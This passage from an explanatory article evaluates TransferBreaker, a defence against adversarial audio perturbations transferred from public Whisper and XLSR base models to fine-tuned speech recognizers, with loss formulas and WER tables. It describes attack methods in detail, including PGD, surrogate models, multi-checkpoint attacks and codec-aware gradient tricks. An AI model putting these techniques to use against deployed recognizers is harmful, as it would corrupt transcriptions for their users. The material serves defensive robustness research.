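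*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) had already applied a penalty of this form to CLIP, an image encoder used in many vision-language models. The method computed perturbations from the encoder being trained and needed no labels. Putting the new encoder into one such model, LLaVA, without retraining the language model, raised its average score under attack from 1.0 to 26.3 but lowered its clean score from 76.2 to 65.0. A robust Whisper encoder might similarly protect audio language models whose developers left the original encoder unchanged.

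The third part of TransferBreaker computes perturbations on the base model and the fine-tuned model together. At step j of n, PGD uses a weighted sum of their gradients, after scaling each to the same total size:

g = (1 − 0.5 · j/n) · g_b/‖g_b‖₁ + 0.5 · (j/n) · gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁

With ten steps, the fine-tuned model's weight rises from 5% in the first step to 50% in the last. The perturbation starts as an attack on the base model and gradually adapts to the model being fine-tuned. Using equal weights throughout or reversing the order gave a weaker defence.

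The full training loss combines the three parts:

total loss = L(fₜ(x), y) + 4 · L(fₜ(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖hₜ(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖₂²

Here fₜ is the fine-tuned model and y is the correct transcript. The first term rewards correct transcripts of clean speech, the second does the same for perturbed speech, and the third is the encoder penalty. Each training step uses either a base-model perturbation or a mixed one as δ, chosen at random with equal probability. Using both at every step nearly doubled the training time and lowered Whisper medium's WER under attack only from 24.2% to 23.8%.

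### Accuracy and cost

The table gives WERs for the two Whisper models. Each cell shows the WER on clean speech, then under perturbations from the base model.

| Model | Language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Polish | 9.6 → 86.7% | 12.9 → 44.0% | 12.0 → 24.2% |
| Whisper medium | Portuguese | 12.5 → 83.6% | 16.1 → 42.9% | 15.1 → 21.7% |
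| Whisper medium | Arabic | 24.7 → 110.0% | 28.1 → 58.4% | 26.2 → 36.5% |
| Whisper turbo | Polish | 9.6 → 68.4% | 10.8 → 32.2% | 11.8 → 20.8% |
| Whisper turbo | Portuguese | 12.6 → 75.8% | 12.9 → 45.3% | 12.7 → 19.3% |
| Whisper turbo | Arabic | 24.9 → 106.1% | 28.8 → 52.6% | 26.3 → 38.0% |

Over all twelve combinations, including those with XLSR and MMS-1B, TransferBreaker lowered the average WER under attack to 27.8%. The attack added 8.9 points to WER after TransferBreaker, compared with 22.5 after standard adversarial fine-tuning and 76.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. With about two and a half hours of training speech per language, TransferBreaker also cut Whisper medium's WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0% in Finnish and from 94.3% to 34.6% in Vietnamese.

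Average WER on clean speech is higher after TransferBreaker (18.9%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (16.4%). Most users are never attacked, so they would notice only this loss of accuracy. However, the defended model can be more accurate on degraded recordings. With a low-bitrate phone codec, the Polish Whisper medium had a WER of 15.6% after TransferBreaker and 17.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

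Nafez and colleagues also tried seven other attacks crafted on the base model at the same SNR limit, including Gao and colleagues' speech-aware attack and plain PGD with 1,000 steps. None broke the defence, but six of the seven did more damage than the main attack against Whisper medium in Portuguese. The 1,000-step PGD attack reached 25.3% there, so the 21.7% in the table slightly understates the vulnerability.

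Training with TransferBreaker is much slower. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, a pass over 30 hours of Polish speech with Whisper medium took 5.20 hours, about twelve times as long as ordinary fine-tuning (0.42 hours) and 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial fine-tuning (2.91 hours). Four passes still take less than a day, and the finished model transcribes at the usual speed.

### Attackers who train their own copy

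An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can use it too, by training a surrogate (a stand-in for the private model) from the same base model and computing perturbations on it. To simulate this, Nafez and colleagues trained surrogates on audiobook recordings from Multilingual LibriSpeech, whereas the private models were trained on volunteers' recordings from Common Voice. The table shows the WER of the Polish Whisper medium model after training with different parts of the method.

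| Training | Clean | Attack from base model | Attack from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| base-model perturbations | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| base-model perturbations, encoder penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% |
| base-model and standard perturbations | 13.1% | 30.2% | 46.8% |
| base-model and mixed perturbations | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| full TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

Defending the private model only against attacks from the base model left it highly vulnerable to attacks from surrogates. Adding mixed perturbations to the training reduced that vulnerability but made attacks from the base model more effective. If developers could be sure that attackers would never train a surrogate, they would do better to leave the mixed perturbations out.

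Training on base-model perturbations still leaves the fine-tuned model vulnerable to the mixed perturbations. Nafez and colleagues computed these on the base model together with the model in the first row, and the resulting WER was 70.0% on the base model and 63.3% on the fine-tuned one. Perturbations that damage both models therefore still existed, but attacks using only the base model's gradients no longer found them.

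Against surrogates, TransferBreaker is hardly better than the standard defence. Averaged over six Polish and Portuguese models, the WER was 43.1% with TransferBreaker and 45.0% with standard adversarial fine-tuning, a small difference for an experiment without error bars. Under white-box attacks, the two defences differed by no more than 0.6 points in any test. TransferBreaker's clear advantage is against attackers who use the public base model unmodified.

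### Different data, different seed

In a more demanding test, the attacker also had the private training data. The surrogate had the same base weights, data, method and settings as the private model, and only the random seed differed. The table shows the defended models' WER under attacks from each source. The figures in brackets are the increase over the clean WER as a share of the white-box increase.

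| Source of the perturbations | Whisper medium, Polish | XLSR, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | XLSR, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| public base model | 24.2% (27%) | 24.8% (21%) | 21.7% (15%) | 32.7% (24%) |
| surrogate, other data | 44.1% (71%) | 40.7% (63%) | 44.7% (69%) | 48.9% (67%) |
| surrogate, same data, other seed | 48.6% (80%) | 45.2% (75%) | 49.1% (79%) | 53.4% (80%) |
| private model itself | 57.5% (100%) | 54.5% (100%) | 58.3% (100%) | 61.0% (100%) |

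The gap between the last two rows is 8.9 points for Whisper medium in Polish and between 7.6 and 9.3 points overall. The two models differ only by chance in training, such as in the order of the recordings or the type of perturbation drawn at each step. These differences reduced the damage by a fifth to a quarter compared with the white-box attack. Nafez and colleagues attribute the reduction to the different paths that the two models' weights take during training.

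The attacker lost only another 4.4 or 4.5 points when the surrogate was trained on other data. Chance therefore mattered more than the switch from volunteers' recordings to audiobooks. Surprisingly, the effect of the data was almost identical in all four cases. Each case had only one surrogate, so it is hard to tell how much these gaps would change with another seed.

Even so, attacks transferred far more between the models in this experiment than they do between separately trained recognizers. None of the targeted perturbations transferred between Abdullah and colleagues' copies of DeepSpeech, even when the copies were trained with the same data and seed. The fine-tuned models all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably explains much of the difference. But the attacks on them were untargeted, and untargeted attacks transfer more easily.

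TransferBreaker trained the private models to resist exactly the perturbations in the first row, so the low figures there do not mean that a base model and its derivative naturally have little in common. After ordinary fine-tuning, 75% of the damage to Whisper medium in Polish survived. The two surrogate rows are a better guide to what siblings share, though ordinary fine-tuning might give different figures.

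Attackers could also combine several surrogates. Nafez and colleagues simultaneously attacked six checkpoints from one surrogate's training run, which raised the WER of the Polish Whisper medium from 44.1% to 46.4%. The six checkpoints shared most of the run's random choices, so surrogates trained with different seeds might work better.

### Cleaning the audio first

A developer can also process each recording before transcription instead of changing the recognizer. Nafez and colleagues tried two such defences on ordinary fine-tuned versions of Whisper medium. One was CleanUNet, a network that removes background noise. The other was a diffusion purifier, which adds noise to a recording and then uses a generative model to reconstruct clean speech.

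CleanUNet had little effect on clean accuracy, but WER under attack was still 64.2% in Polish and 62.5% in Portuguese. The purifier had lower WER under attack, at 51.8% and 54.4%, but it raised clean WER from 9.6% to 23.1% in Polish and from 12.5% to 29.4% in Portuguese. Both defences did worse under attack than standard adversarial fine-tuning.

Purification harms the transcription of clean audio more in some studies than in others. On English audiobooks, Liao and colleagues found that the diffusion purifier AudioPure raised Whisper small's clean WER only from 4.8% to 6.2%. It cut the WER under PGD from 61.1% to 8.4%, but under the stronger variance-tuned waveform attack, the WER after purification was still 42.4%. The two studies used different languages, recordings and purifiers, so it is unclear which difference explains why purification did so much more harm in Polish and Portuguese.

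Neural audio codecs look more promising at first. They compress speech by converting it to vectors and replacing these with the nearest entries in a series of learned lists, called codebooks, which can discard the fine detail of a perturbation. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) reports that passing attacked recordings through each of three neural codecs before transcription by Whisper base reduced the WER from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%, compared with about 19% for the conventional formats MP3 and Opus.

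That attack ignored the codec. Choosing the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, so an attack that accounts for the codec needs an approximation. A common one computes gradients as if the codec left the audio unchanged. Even with a perturbation cap five times as high, an attack using this approximation produced a WER of only about 7%, lower than the attack that ignored the codec. Prescott and colleagues found that this new attack was optimizing poorly. When they replaced the choice of a single entry with a weighted average of nearby entries, the attack did substantially more damage, especially when the codec used few codebooks.

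A codec could therefore help against a perturbation that an attacker computed on public Whisper without knowing about the codec. But codecs are public too, and an attacker can include one in the calculation. Prescott and colleagues did not test transfer between models, so the benefit for a fine-tuned Whisper is unknown.

Similar defences also did poorly for images. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, computed universal perturbations on public image encoders and applied them to classifiers built on those encoders. They tried 19 types of image processing, including noise, blur and compression, and at least 40% of one attack's images still worked even at the strongest settings. Removing 60% of an encoder's parameters barely weakened the attacks, although accuracy fell by nearly 30%. Against distilled encoders, the average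 attack success rate was above 50%. Pruning or distilling Whisper is therefore unlikely to be enough to protect it.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose two-stage adversarial fine-tuning. In the first stage, the encoder learns from attacked images at a very low learning rate, while a penalty preserves the relative positions of images in its output. The second stage uses ordinary training, but only on the layers that contribute least to robustness. Like TransferBreaker, this method is meant to make the encoder robust without losing what it learned in pretraining. *Downstream Transfer Attack* reports that adversarial training on perturbations made for individual images protected against transfer much better than training on universal ones. TransferBreaker also computes a separate perturbation for each recording.

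### Attacks that the defence has not faced

No one appears to have published an independent test of TransferBreaker. The TransferBreaker paper offers no guarantee of robustness and tests only untargeted attacks that add perturbations to the waveform. Resistance to these attacks may not extend to other kinds. When Liao and colleagues trained Whisper small to resist attacks, its WER under PGD stayed between 8% and 10%, but the model remained vulnerable to their feature-vocoder attack.

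The TransferBreaker experiments also did not test perturbations computed on a different public checkpoint, such as using turbo to attack a defended Whisper medium. Every attacker used the private model's own base, a surrogate trained from it, or the private model itself. Training against one base model may not protect against attacks computed on others, especially if it works partly by making the private model sensitive to different changes in the sound than its base is.

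*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a defence for image classifiers, suggests a remedy. The researchers trained classifiers on perturbations from three or four public models, chosen to represent different training methods. They then attacked the classifiers with perturbations made on 24 public models using 11 algorithms. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, accuracy under the strongest attack was 62%, compared with 36% for the best model from standard adversarial training. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 78%, only two points below that of an undefended model.

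Sitawarin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot train their own model, but attacks built with such surrogates succeeded against models trained only on base-model perturbations. A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping TransferBreaker's mixed perturbations and drawing the rest from several Whisper checkpoints, such as small, large-v3 and turbo, instead of from one base model.
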